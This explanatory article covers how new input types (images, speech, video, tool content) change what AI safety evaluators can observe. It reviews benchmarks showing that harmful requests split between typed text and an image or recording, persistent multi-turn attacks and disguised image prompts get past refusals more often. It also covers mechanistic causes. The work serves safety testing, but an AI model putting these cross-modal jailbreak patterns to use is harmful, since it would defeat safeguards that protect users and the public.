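# How adding input modalities changes which AI failures evaluators can still see

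## What does a new kind of input change for the people testing a model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text to produce text. Early models accepted only text. Many current ones also accept photographs, speech, video, web pages or pictures of a computer screen, and developers often add such inputs to a product that people already use. Each form of input is called a *modality*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also use the word for outputs, including a robot's movements, but most of the trouble for testers starts with inputs.

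*Tool input* is content that a model receives from a tool it uses, such as search results, a document or a screenshot. Tool input can overlap with image input, since a screenshot is an image, but they differ in who chose the content. A user uploads a photo on purpose, whereas a web page that a search tool fetches comes from a stranger, and quite possibly neither the user nor the developer has read it.

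An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, where it is vulnerable or what effects it may have, before or after release. Testers collect inputs, run the model on them and score the responses by hand, by a fixed rule or with a second model as judge. A *benchmark* is a standardised set of tasks for comparing models. Some evaluations measure ability, such as skill at arithmetic or reading charts, and others measure safety, such as whether the model refuses to help with a crime. Developers usually summarise the results in a *system card*, a report they publish with the model.

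Suppose a developer has done all this for a text model and then lets users attach photos. This *modality extension* leaves the testers with no obvious rule for which of their old results still hold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), knowing a system's modalities helps in judging which tasks it might manage and which threats it might pose. Accepted inputs can differ even within a model family. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemma-4-31B as taking text, images and video, while the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B also takes audio, so good safety results for the larger model are no evidence about speech.

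### Three ways to add an input

A developer can make an existing language model accept images or recordings by adding two parts. An *encoder* turns the image or recording into lists of numbers, and a *projector* converts those lists into the format the language model uses internally for words. An and colleagues call this arrangement late fusion.

Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff built such a system for three-dimensional objects in *Projector Is All You Train* (2026). Each object starts as a cloud of 8,192 coloured points. The encoder reduces the cloud to 513 lists of 384 numbers, and the projector expands each list to 4,096 numbers, the length that their language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, uses to represent a word. The language model then processes the object much as it would a 513-word passage. The projector has about 11 million adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 8 billion in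 the language model.

Whether old test results still apply depends on which parts of the model the developer trained. If only the projector changed, the language model is unchanged, and old results on text-only prompts still describe it. If the developer also trained the language model, they may not. When Iskandar and colleagues did this with Llama, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 87.0% to 0.6%, and its score on a programming test fell from 64.0% to zero. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed at 92.3% on the maths problems but fell from 83.6% to 67.8% on a test of following instructions. The Llama result is extreme (16 hours of training on one chip, on a narrow set of object descriptions), and any commercial developer would notice a drop that large. A drop of a few points on refusals would be much easier to miss. The experiment measured ability, not safety, but it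 is reason enough to rerun the text tests whenever the language model has changed.

Other developers train on several modalities from the start. In the purest version, which An and colleagues call early fusion, a single procedure converts text, images and sound into the same kind of unit, and one network learns from all of them. In a middle version, separate encoders feed a network trained jointly on several modalities. Either way, the model may have no earlier text-only version whose test results could carry over. The developer may still release the input types to the public one at a time, in which case adding one changes the product but not the model.

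Adding a tool requires no training. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a specification for connecting models to outside software, lets tools return text, images or audio. A company that connects an existing model to a screenshot tool has extended the model's inputs, perhaps without the developer knowing. Even a text-only model can receive speech through a tool that transcribes it.

The new input can also change what evaluators score in a single test. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) scores a text model on its outputs, an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) on its whole sequence of actions, and a multimodal model on how its modalities relate, such as whether a caption matches its picture. An agent that works from screenshots needs both of the last two kinds of scoring.

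### Four ways a failure stays unseen

A failure is *observable* if it occurs in a test somebody ran and the scorer, human or automated, records it as a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar requirement into a method for deciding when to stop testing. The method scores each test's recorded output, A, with a function fail(A) that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A has to contain enough information to compute fail(A). If a lab keeps only the transcript of a spoken conversation, no scorer can detect a mocking tone of voice, because A doesn't include it.

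Many failures go unseen because nobody tested the type of input that causes them. Suppose a bank tests its customer assistant on thousands of typed questions, then updates its app to let customers send voice notes. If the assistant now mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", the bank's test records won't show it. Nor will they show whether the assistant refuses spoken requests that it would refuse if typed. Raza and colleagues recommend writing "N/A" wherever no suitable test exists, so that nobody reads the gap as a failure. The label is just as useful for keeping people from reading the gap as a pass.

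A model can also fail a test in a way that **the scorer cannot detect**. For example, a user photographs a medicine box and asks about the dose, and the model answers "two tablets a day" when the printed dose is one. A scorer who has the written answer but not the photo sees a clear, polite sentence and passes it.

Automatic scoring can also produce misleading gains. After Iskandar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on three-dimensional objects, its score on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. The scoring method compared only the probabilities the model gave to the listed answer options, not the text it would write. On open-ended questions, the retrained models sometimes answered a request for a number with something like a caption, and the 4B model's score on one such test, RealWorldQA, fell from 74.1% to 69.5%. Iskandar and colleagues concluded that vision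 had not improved and that the higher scores were misleading.

Li and colleagues show that a test can tolerate an imperfect automatic scorer as long as every true failure, including those the scorer passed, has some chance of being checked against the truth. Otherwise, a scorer that always misses one type of failure breaks the guarantee. In one of their experiments on records of coding agents, testing with perfect labels took 3,045 sessions on average, while a method that met this condition with only 896 trustworthy labels took 8,943. The check also needs the right evidence, because another grader who lacks the photo of the medicine box will pass the same wrong answer.

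A third possibility is that **a shortcut or a leak produced the right answer**. A model asked for the colour of the banana in a picture will usually be correct if it answers "yellow", whether or not it used the picture. The word "banana" is a *shortcut* here, a cue that yields the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Leakage* occurs when answers or strong hints reach the model by a route other than the evidence it should use, such as a revealing file name or a test question that was in the training data. In both cases, the correct answer hides the missing ability. Some models score well on image questions even with the image removed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes a shared measurement problem that extends beyond images, in which scores improve while the ability or safety property behind them stays uncertain. Raza and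 colleagues propose rerunning tests with one modality removed, and checking text, images and audio separately for overlap with the training data.

Finally, **the model may not yet understand the input well enough to misbehave**. Suppose a user photographs a scrawled note that asks for a neighbour's private phone number. The model cannot read the handwriting, so it comments on the notebook instead, and the testers record a pass. The next version can read the handwriting, but nobody has tested whether it would refuse the request. Unlike a grader's mistake, the pass was correct when the testers recorded it, but it no longer applies once the model can read the note.

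Evaluators can catch much of this by checking whether the model understood the input. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to transcribe the text in an image before comparing how the models responded to it. On a set of simple equations, the smallest model, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, transcribed none correctly and instead copied the example from its instructions. A safety test that gave that model requests as images would mostly have measured whether it could read them. The strongest models in the study read almost everything, so the problem is becoming less common for printed text, but it can recur with each new kind of input.

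### What a clean result covers

*Coverage* is the share of a deployed model's possible inputs, and of the risks they carry, that an evaluation has sampled. A product that accepts text, images, audio, video and tool input can receive 2^5 − 1 = 31 combinations of input types, since each type is either present or absent and a request can't be empty. Five of these contain a single type, and the other 26 mix two or more. Four input types allow only 15 combinations, so adding the fifth more than doubles the number.

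Text-only testing covers one of 31 input combinations. That figure overstates the gap if nine in ten requests are plain text, and many of the 31 combinations will rarely occur. But it also ignores the order of the inputs, the number of images and the language of the speech, all of which add cases to test. It is a rough measure of how much a new input type adds to what could be tested, and evaluators shouldn't use it as a work plan.

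Within a single combination, testers can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate even when they see no failures. If they run 1,000 independent text prompts and the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound after a clean run. For n clean tests, the bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The exact formula gives a bound of 0.57% for zero harms in 520 prompts and 0.14% for zero in 2,100. These bounds are useful, but they still allow for many failures at scale. A service that answers a million such prompts a day could fail nearly 3,000 times daily and still be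 consistent with the clean run of 1,000.

The bound assumes that the prompts are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few, and a model that handles one wording will tend to handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1.9 if they come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family. The thousand prompts then count as about 526 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.6%. Kaur treats this substitution as a first approximation, but assuming independence certainly makes the bound too low.

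The bound also holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks. Text prompts cannot meet the condition for requests that include images. If one request in ten includes an image, a thousand text prompts without a failure limit the failure rate on the other nine-tenths to 0.3%, but the rate on requests with images could be as high as 100%, so the bound for the whole product is about 10.3%. Nobody expects every image to cause a failure, but ruling that out takes either tests with images or an argument that the text results carry over to images.

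Testers can sometimes correct for this by reweighting their results. According to Li and colleagues, the guarantee carries over if, for every input, the ratio of its frequency in deployment to its frequency in testing is known and stays below some fixed ceiling. If images make up 10% of real requests and 1% of test prompts, and the mix is otherwise the same, the ratio for images is ten. Testers can correct for that, but they need a larger sample. If the test set has no images, reweighting is impossible because the ratio would require dividing by zero.

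### When a second input exposes failures

A new kind of input makes testing harder, but it can also help, because testers can compare two versions of the same request. Terragni (2026) explains the principle in *From Untestable to Testable*. Software engineers call it metamorphic testing, and it dates from 1998. A tester who has no answer key may still know how two answers should relate. For example, squaring a number and squaring its negative must give the same result. Similarly, a model should give the same answer to a typed sum and a photograph of that sum. If the answers differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without needing to know the correct answer.

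A test like this, in which only the form of the request differs, is a *matched comparison*. In the study by van Sprang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was one of the two most consistent models. Yet among the questions whose text it could transcribe and that it answered correctly in at least one form, it failed 8.7% in another form. Some of those failures were on the typed version, and the image version helped reveal them.

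The best figures on how far to trust a mismatch or a match come from text alone. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 such rules to three older language models in about 560,000 tests, and on average 18% of the tests broke the rule. The team inspected 937 of these violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. Many false alarms arose because a rewording had changed the meaning, a risk that should be smaller when the second version is a faithful picture of the first. In about 11% of cases, the comparison flagged a problem that the answer key for the original question had missed. In about 27%, the original answer was wrong but the comparison raised no alarm, which will always happen when a model makes the same mistake in both forms.

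## Do refusals learned on text hold for images, sound and video?

Refusals learned on text partly hold for images, sound and video. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as help with fraud or malware, and most published work on this training deals with text. Several models refuse a request about as reliably when it is printed in a picture or read aloud as when it is typed. Most refuse less reliably when part of the request is typed and the rest is in a picture or recording. The difference ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the model and what the testers compared.

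Studies usually report the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed. Some report a refusal rate instead. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also misread the request or give a harmless answer without refusing.

### One request in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converts 972 harmful requests from five existing safety datasets into 24 forms each, for a total of 23,328 test inputs. Four forms use a single kind of input (text, image, video or audio). Another eight combine typed text with an image, a video or a recording, and the last 12 combine text and speech with an image or a video. The images and videos show printed words, a generated scene or both. The speech is synthetic, with or without background noise. In the mixed forms, the phrase that makes the request harmful is in the image, video or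 recording, and the typed text refers to it. Apart from the noise, the requests are plain, and the benchmark contains no *jailbreaks* (inputs written to make a model give help that its safety training should make it refuse).

A matched comparison only works if all versions of an item mean the same thing. For printed words and speech, the team ran text or speech recognition on the items and corrected mismatches until none remained. Generated scenes are harder to check. Two AI models compared each scene with the original phrase, and 77% of the scenes passed in the first round. After a second attempt at the failures, 96 of 1,944 still went to human reviewers. A picture of an abstract idea can't carry exactly the same meaning as a phrase, so the comparisons that use printed words and speech are cleaner.

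### Counting only what the model understood

An ordinary ASR counts it as a safe outcome when a model simply fails to understand a harmful request. To avoid this, Pan and colleagues asked each model a separate, harmless question about what it perceived in the input. Five judge models compared the description with the original request and voted on whether the model had understood. The team then calculated a *conditional ASR*:

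conditional ASR = harmful responses to understood inputs ÷ all understood inputs

Suppose a model understands all of 100 typed harmful requests and helps with 20 of them. When the same requests are spoken, it understands only 40 and helps with 16. Its conditional attack success rate (ASR), the share of understood requests it helps with, doubles from 20% to 40%, but its ordinary ASR falls from 20% to 16%, which makes speech look safer. If misunderstood inputs never lead to harm, the ordinary ASR is the conditional ASR multiplied by the share of inputs understood, here 40% × 40% = 16%. If the next version of the model understands 90% of the spoken requests and otherwise behaves the same, the ordinary ASR will rise to 36%. A tester who tracked only the ordinary ASR would think the model had become worse at refusing, when the whole increase came from better speech comprehension.

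The conditional rate also has weaknesses. A model may understand different requests in different forms, so its rates for text and speech may not cover the same requests, and those it understands through background noise may be simpler. Counting only requests that the model understood in every form would fix this but shrink the sample. A cautious model may also decline to describe a disturbing picture. If the judges treat that as a failure to understand, the model's most careful responses are excluded from the count and its conditional ASR rises.

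The judges make mistakes too. In a check on 500 responses, their majority vote on whether a response was harmful matched that of three human annotators 89.6% of the time. Differences of a few points between forms therefore mean little, though these problems seem unlikely to produce a gap of 20 points or more.

### Results for 11 models

This table gives the conditional ASRs that Pan and colleagues measured, averaged over the forms in each group.

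| Model | One kind of input | Text plus one other | Text, speech and image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 26.9% | 33.5% | 37.9% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.7% | 36.5% | 46.3% |
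| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

All 11 models were less safe in the last column than in the first. The difference ranged from 4.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 42.5 for MiniCPM-o 2.6, with a median of 20.7.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help at similar rates on single-modality inputs (6.8% and 7.3%). On audio-visual inputs, Gemini 3 Pro did so more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro (27.5% against 11.3%). Their refusal rates on those inputs were close (63.5% and 66.8%), so counting only refusals would have missed most of the difference, which came from what the models did when they didn't refuse.

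The first column averages text, image, video and audio, each on its own, so it is not a text baseline, but it does limit how high the rate for any one of them can be. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.9% over the four forms, and since no rate can be negative, none can have exceeded 15.5%. The model averaged 20.5% when typed text came with one other input. Gemini 3 Flash therefore failed more often, on average, when a request was spread over two kinds of input than when the whole request was printed, spoken or given in any other single form.

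MiniCPM-o 2.6 shows the same pattern more directly, because Pan and colleagues also report its rate for text alone, 15.6%. The four single forms averaged 17.6%, so the image, video and audio versions must have averaged about 18%, hardly worse than text. The rate was 62.3% for a typed message plus printed words in an image, 49.8% for a typed message plus speech, and 61.3% for all three. Nearly all of the increase came with the first extra input, and adding speech to the image made no further difference.

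### Why a consistency score can mislead

Pan and colleagues also score how evenly a model behaves across the 24 forms. They first give each form a safety score between 0 and 1:

safety score = (1 − conditional ASR) × (1 + 0.5 × refusal rate) ÷ 1.5

The refusal rate here also counts only inputs the model understood. The consistency score is exp(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores. If all 24 are identical, the consistency score is 1. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.61, and 0.2 gives 0.37.

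The consistency score doesn't depend on how high the safety scores are, so a model that helped with every harmful request in every form would get a perfect 1. Unified-IO2 has the highest consistency score of the 11 models, at 0.83, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.82, but it gave harmful help in roughly 58% to 65% of the cases it understood in every group of forms. Interpreting the consistency score therefore requires the ASR as well.

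Some of the published safety scores also don't seem to follow from the formula. For Gemini 3 Pro on audio-visual inputs, the published rates give about 0.64, whereas the paper reports 0.75. Averaging over 12 forms could shift the result slightly, but not by that much. If this is an error, it would also affect the consistency scores. Gemini 3 Pro's consistency score could be at most about 0.68 when recalculated from the conditional attack success rates, compared with the published 0.79. The conditional attack success rates are the better figures to rely on because they don't depend on the formula.

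### How far safety training on text carries over

The most direct way to check whether refusals learned on text hold elsewhere is to give a model more safety training on text, then test it on other modalities. Pan and colleagues did this with MiniCPM-o 2.6. They found public safety-training datasets only for text and for images with text. The table shows the conditional ASR before training and after training on one dataset of each type.

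| Extra safety training | Text | Text and printed image | Text and speech | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Images with text (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

Training the model to refuse harmful requests in text cut its rate of harmful help by 63% for text, 35% for printed images and 46% for speech. The refusals carried over only partly, and the model still gave harmful help seven times as often with a printed image as with text alone. A developer who checked only the text results would have overestimated how well the training worked for images and speech.

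Training on images with text worked as well as text-only training for text requests and far better for everything else, including speech, which the training data did not contain. The ranking was the same with a second pair of datasets. After the VLGuard training, the model refused 72% of harmful requests printed in images, up from 28%. Its accuracy on a general test of image and audio understanding fell only from 44.8% to 43.7%, so it had not simply stopped answering. However, that test doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

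The team then converted the training examples into the matching forms. This helped a little more, but least for requests that combined text, image and speech. These results come from one fairly weak model, so the percentages may not apply to others.

### When neither half is harmful alone

In Pan and colleagues' mixed forms, the harmful phrase appears in the picture or the recording. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the picture and the question are each harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, a user photographs some household chemicals and asks whether they can go into the same sprayer. The safety part of the benchmark has 1,087 such items. For the text version, a language model merged the picture and the question into one sentence. A judge model then marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

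Of the 13 models with both scores, 12 scored 0.2 to 13.8 points lower on safety when they had to use the picture. MiniCPM-4.5 scored 4.7 points higher. The median change was a drop of 8.3 points.

That gap is small compared with how badly the models did on text, where between 40.2% and 70.5% of their answers were safe. Qwen3-VL-8B had almost no gap (70.5% on text and 70.3% with pictures), but about three in ten of its answers were still unsafe. It may have done better than the other models partly because it refuses readily. In the main results it answered only 63% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, the lowest share of any model, although another table in the same paper gives the figure as 84%.

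The text version is also easier for a reason that has little to do with refusals. When a sentence names the two chemicals, the model only has to know that they shouldn't be mixed, but with the photo it must first recognise them. Liu and colleagues did not set aside the items that a model misread. In Pan and colleagues' tests, a model that misunderstands a request to write malware looks safe, whereas here a model that fails to recognise a bottle of bleach looks unsafe because it approves the mixture. Some of the 8 points therefore reflect poor recognition. The user is in the same danger either way, but better refusal training won't help a model that can't identify the bottle.

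The choice of items probably also widened the gap. When the team adapted items from existing datasets, they kept only those to which one vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave an unsafe or doubtful answer in picture form. This selection makes pictures look worse than they would in a neutral sample. The effect should be strongest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, whose gap was 9.3 points, but the other models will share some of its weaknesses.

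### Spoken requests

*AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark for models that accept audio, includes a set of spoken jailbreaks that other researchers had used against GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 97.8% and 99.4% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3%, Qwen2.5-Omni 51.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 25.0%.

The test had no typed version, so for most of these models the figures can't show whether speech made a difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have refused just as few of the requests if they had been typed. A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that all the other responses were harmful. In Pan and colleagues' tests on single inputs, at least a fifth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to requests it understood were neither refusals nor harmful.

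For GPT-4o, though, *AHELM* provides a rough text control. It also tested three systems in which a separate program transcribed the speech and GPT-4o answered the transcript. These systems refused between 97.8% and 98.9% of requests, practically the same as the versions that received the audio directly. The reported percentages fit a set of about 180 requests, so the whole difference amounts to two or three requests.

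This is good evidence that speech doesn't necessarily weaken refusals. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o handles speech safely in general, because the test used attacks that were already public and aimed at GPT-4o. *AHELM* notes that OpenAI may have fixed this specific weakness after the original researchers reported it.

### Switching form in the middle of a conversation

The clearest result against a general gap comes from *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *MUSE* tested six target models in about 11,700 runs, using an attacking model that pursued 200 harmful goals in conversations of up to ten turns. For two attack procedures, it compared text-only conversations with ones that rotated through the modalities each target accepted, which were at most text, image, audio and video.

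Testing two procedures on six models, with two definitions of success (full help only, or partial help as well), gave 24 comparisons. Switching did not reliably help the attacker in any of them. In 18, the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, and in the other six, plain text succeeded more often. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one difference remained statistically significant, an 11.9-point drop in full success when switching was used against GPT-4o. Averaged over the six models, switching lowered full success from about 29% to 24% under one procedure and from 27% to 24% under the other.

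Persisting with a request mattered much more than the form it took. A single typed request got full help 3.1% of the time on average, while the most effective procedure, which used only text, eventually succeeded on about 75% of the goals.

This result differs from the large gaps that Pan and colleagues found, even though both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its conditional ASR rose by 31 points on audio-visual inputs in Pan and colleagues' study, while switching forms gave attackers no reliable advantage over it in Wang and colleagues' study. The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues only re-rendered text. Their software read each message aloud, printed it on an image or combined the two into a video. The whole message stayed in one piece, as in the first column of Pan and colleagues' table, where most models also did fairly well. The pictures showed only words, and no typed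 sentence depended on them for its meaning.

Wang and colleagues did not check whether the target model had understood each recording or image, so a misunderstood turn would count in the model's favour. Some turns remained in text, which may have given the model enough context to recognise where the conversation was heading. *MUSE* shows that changing the form of messages from turn to turn is a poor way to attack these models, but it doesn't test photographs, sounds other than speech, or requests split between forms.

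### When text is the weaker point

Adversarial requests can also succeed more often as text than with an image. In another test, 26 professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 363 adversarial requests in two versions, one typed and one that included an image. Human raters gave 82,256 harm ratings to the answers from four older commercial models and their four successors.

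Among the older models, GPT-4o complied with 30% of the typed versions and 9% of those with images. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Pixtral 12B also complied more often with the typed versions, by 7 and 2 points. Qwen VL Plus complied more often with the image versions, at 47% against 31% for text. For three of the four successors, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two rates were within 2 points of each other. The fourth, Pixtral Large, still complied more often with the typed versions, at 60% against 50%.

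These numbers deserve some caution because the published results are inconsistent. The figures above come from the detailed appendix, where typed requests worked better on three of the four older models. The main text says they worked better on all four, but the attack success rates it quotes for individual models don't support this. For example, it lists GPT-4o at 4.3% for text and 6.7% for images. The appendix is more believable because its figures average out to roughly the overall rates in the main text (35% for text and 31% for images), while the main text's individual figures do not.

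The typed versions were also more explicit, because they had to name any person or building that the other versions showed in a photo. This could shift the result in either direction, since a name makes the intent plainer but also gives the model more information.

### How large the gap is

When a whole request moves from text into one other form, the gap is often close to zero. It was a point or two for GPT-4o with speech and averaged about 3 points for MiniCPM-o 2.6. In *MUSE*, switching gave attackers no reliable advantage. This depends mainly on nobody having tried to disguise the request. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that, against Claude Haiku 4.5, one kind of disguised request succeeded 40.9% of the time as an image and 10.7% as text.

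Gaps are larger when the model has to combine inputs, commonly 10 to 30 points. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, the increase from text alone to text with a printed image was 47 points. *CSR-Bench* reports a smaller gap of around 8 points, but many of the models had already failed on its typed requests.

Both the size and the direction of the gap seem to change between generations of a model family. The rise from single to audio-visual inputs grew from 4 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 21 in Gemini 3 Pro, but shrank from 31 points to 25 between the Flash versions of the same generations. GPT-4o's 21-point weakness on typed requests was gone in GPT-5. A developer therefore can't measure the gap once and subtract it from later text results.

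If a model reads words in images and understands speech well, its refusals of typed requests are a reasonable first guess at whether it will refuse plain requests made entirely as an image of text or entirely in speech. They are a poor guide to how it will handle messages that combine typed text with pictures or recordings, which is how people normally use a chatbot that accepts attachments.

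## Why can the same request get a different answer when it arrives as an image or a recording?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can apply to the same model. An image may push the model's internal state towards the region it normally occupies for safe requests. Training on images or recordings may weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Or that tendency may be intact but depend on features that words trigger and pictures mostly don't. This last explanation fits recent models best. The internal-state explanation is the most precisely worked out, but its main evidence comes from two older models, and several newer ones behave differently.

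### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every *token* (a word, part of a word or patch of an image). This list is the token's *activation*, and researchers can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They often study the activation of the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to start its answer.

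Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied these activations in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, two language models with an added image encoder. They collected safe and unsafe requests that included an image, then made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. To find the direction in which "safe" lies, they averaged the activations of each group of text requests and subtracted:

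s = mean(safe text) − mean(unsafe text)

This is a *difference-in-means direction*. The shift caused by the image is another difference of means, taken at the same layer:

m = mean(unsafe requests with images) − mean(unsafe text)

The cosine similarity between the shift in activations caused by the image (m) and the safe direction (s) is (m · s) ÷ (|m| |s|). It is 1 if the image moves activations exactly in the safe direction, 0 if it moves them at right angles to that direction, and negative if it moves them towards "unsafe".

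Suppose activations had only two numbers. Safe text averages (3, 1), unsafe text averages (1, 1), and unsafe requests with images average (2.5, 4). The shift from unsafe to safe text is then s = (2, 0), the shift from adding images to unsafe requests is m = (1.5, 3), and their cosine similarity is about 0.45. The images move the first number three-quarters of the way from the unsafe average to the safe one. The change in the second number is unrelated to safety and might encode what the pictures show.

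A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tests whether activations contain a given piece of information. Zou and colleagues' probes used a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation to predict whether the request was safe. They trained the probes on four-fifths of the requests and tested them on the rest.

### Results for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4

In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on text were right about 90% of the time, compared with only about 65% for probes trained and tested on requests with images. When Zou and colleagues applied the text-trained probes to requests with images, the probes classified about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Nearly all the errors were unsafe requests classified as safe, as one would expect if images push activations towards "safe".

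The images must also have mixed the safe and unsafe groups together, because a uniform shift can't explain the 65%. If every image moved activations by the same amount in the same direction, the two groups would stay as far apart as before. A probe retrained on requests with images would then only have to move its boundary to be about 90% accurate again, but the retrained probes did much worse.

The team then compared the shift with the models' answers. The cosine similarity between m and s was above 0.7 for unsafe requests that got past the refusals and below 0.2 for those that didn't. Even a blank image gave a positive value, so the team attributed the shift to the presence of an image rather than its content. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only four groups of requests, and the team defined two of them by their outcome, so their attack success rates (ASRs) are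 100% and 0% by construction. The last activation probably also reflects the answer the model is about to give, in which case it would look "safer" before a harmful answer regardless of what caused that answer.

Changing the activations directly is a better test. The team's correction, ShiftDC, captions the image, compares the activations of the image and caption versions, and removes the part of the difference that lies along s:

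corrected = x_image − [(x_image − x_caption) · s ÷ |s|²] s

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the attack success rate for requests printed in images from 69.3% to 39.7%, below the 49.2% for plain text. Scores on two general image benchmarks hardly changed. The position along s therefore affects whether the model refuses.

But multiplying both sides of the formula by s gives corrected · s = x_caption · s, so ShiftDC replaces the image version's position on the safety direction with the caption's. Its success shows that the model can act on a danger described in words, but not that it could have judged the danger from the picture. The correction should also fail if the caption leaves the danger out. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which Qwen3-VL-8B, even with ShiftDC, gave no warning or refusal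 when only the picture revealed that a request was about self-harm.

### What the rival causes predict

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is right | Test that can separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Images shift activations towards "safe" | Any image, even a blank one, makes the model more compliant | Add a blank image to a typed request |
| Multimodal training makes the model forget its refusals | Typed requests also get more harmful answers | Compare typed refusals before and after the training |
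| Image and text embeddings are too far apart | Bringing them closer makes the model safer | Reduce the distance in pretraining without adding safety data |
| Ordinary training on audio weakens refusals | Harmless recordings do damage that their transcripts don't | Train on the same content as audio and as text |
| Refusals depend on features that words trigger | The model refuses written dangers more often than pictured ones | Keep the image and move the danger into the words |

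Zong and colleagues, who built the VLGuard dataset, suggested in 2024 that models forget their refusals during multimodal training. But Zou and colleagues cite two other 2024 papers that found that the language models lost little safety after such training, so forgetting can't explain most of the gap in the models those papers tested. Llama's maths score collapsed after training on three-dimensional objects, which suggests that forgetting could still happen in other models.

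*Embeddings* are the lists of numbers that represent words and image patches as they enter the language model. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) found that in one version of LLaVA, image embeddings were more than 30 times as far from text embeddings as text embeddings were from each other. Across a handful of models, the size of this gap after fine-tuning correlated with the share of unsafe answers at 0.71. The gap already existed after pretraining, when developers typically train only the projector, and its size then correlated with the share of unsafe answers at 0.78. With five models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.71 would occur by chance about one time in five.

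Their training experiment is more convincing. They added a penalty to LLaVA's pretraining for the average squared distance between image and text embeddings, and used no safety data:

total loss = captioning loss + α × average squared distance

Here α is a constant that keeps the penalty from outweighing the captioning task. With the penalty, LLaVA's share of unsafe answers, averaged over seven test sets, fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. In MiniGPT-4, tested on three of the sets, it fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. So the distance contributes to the problem. But the penalty closed only about 15% of the gap between LLaVA and its underlying language model, which gave unsafe answers 12.4% of the time on text. On one set of harmful requests printed in images, the penalty made almost no difference (59.0% before and 58.8% after).

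The distance between embeddings and the activation shift may be parts of one process, since embeddings that start far from text could produce unusual activations in later layers. Neither explains why the wording matters so much when the image stays the same. Xiao and colleagues paired each unsafe image with two prompts with the same intent, one openly harmful and one that appeared harmless. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions produced similar activations on a scale for subject matter but clearly different ones on a scale for refusal. Both versions included the image, so its presence can't account for the difference.

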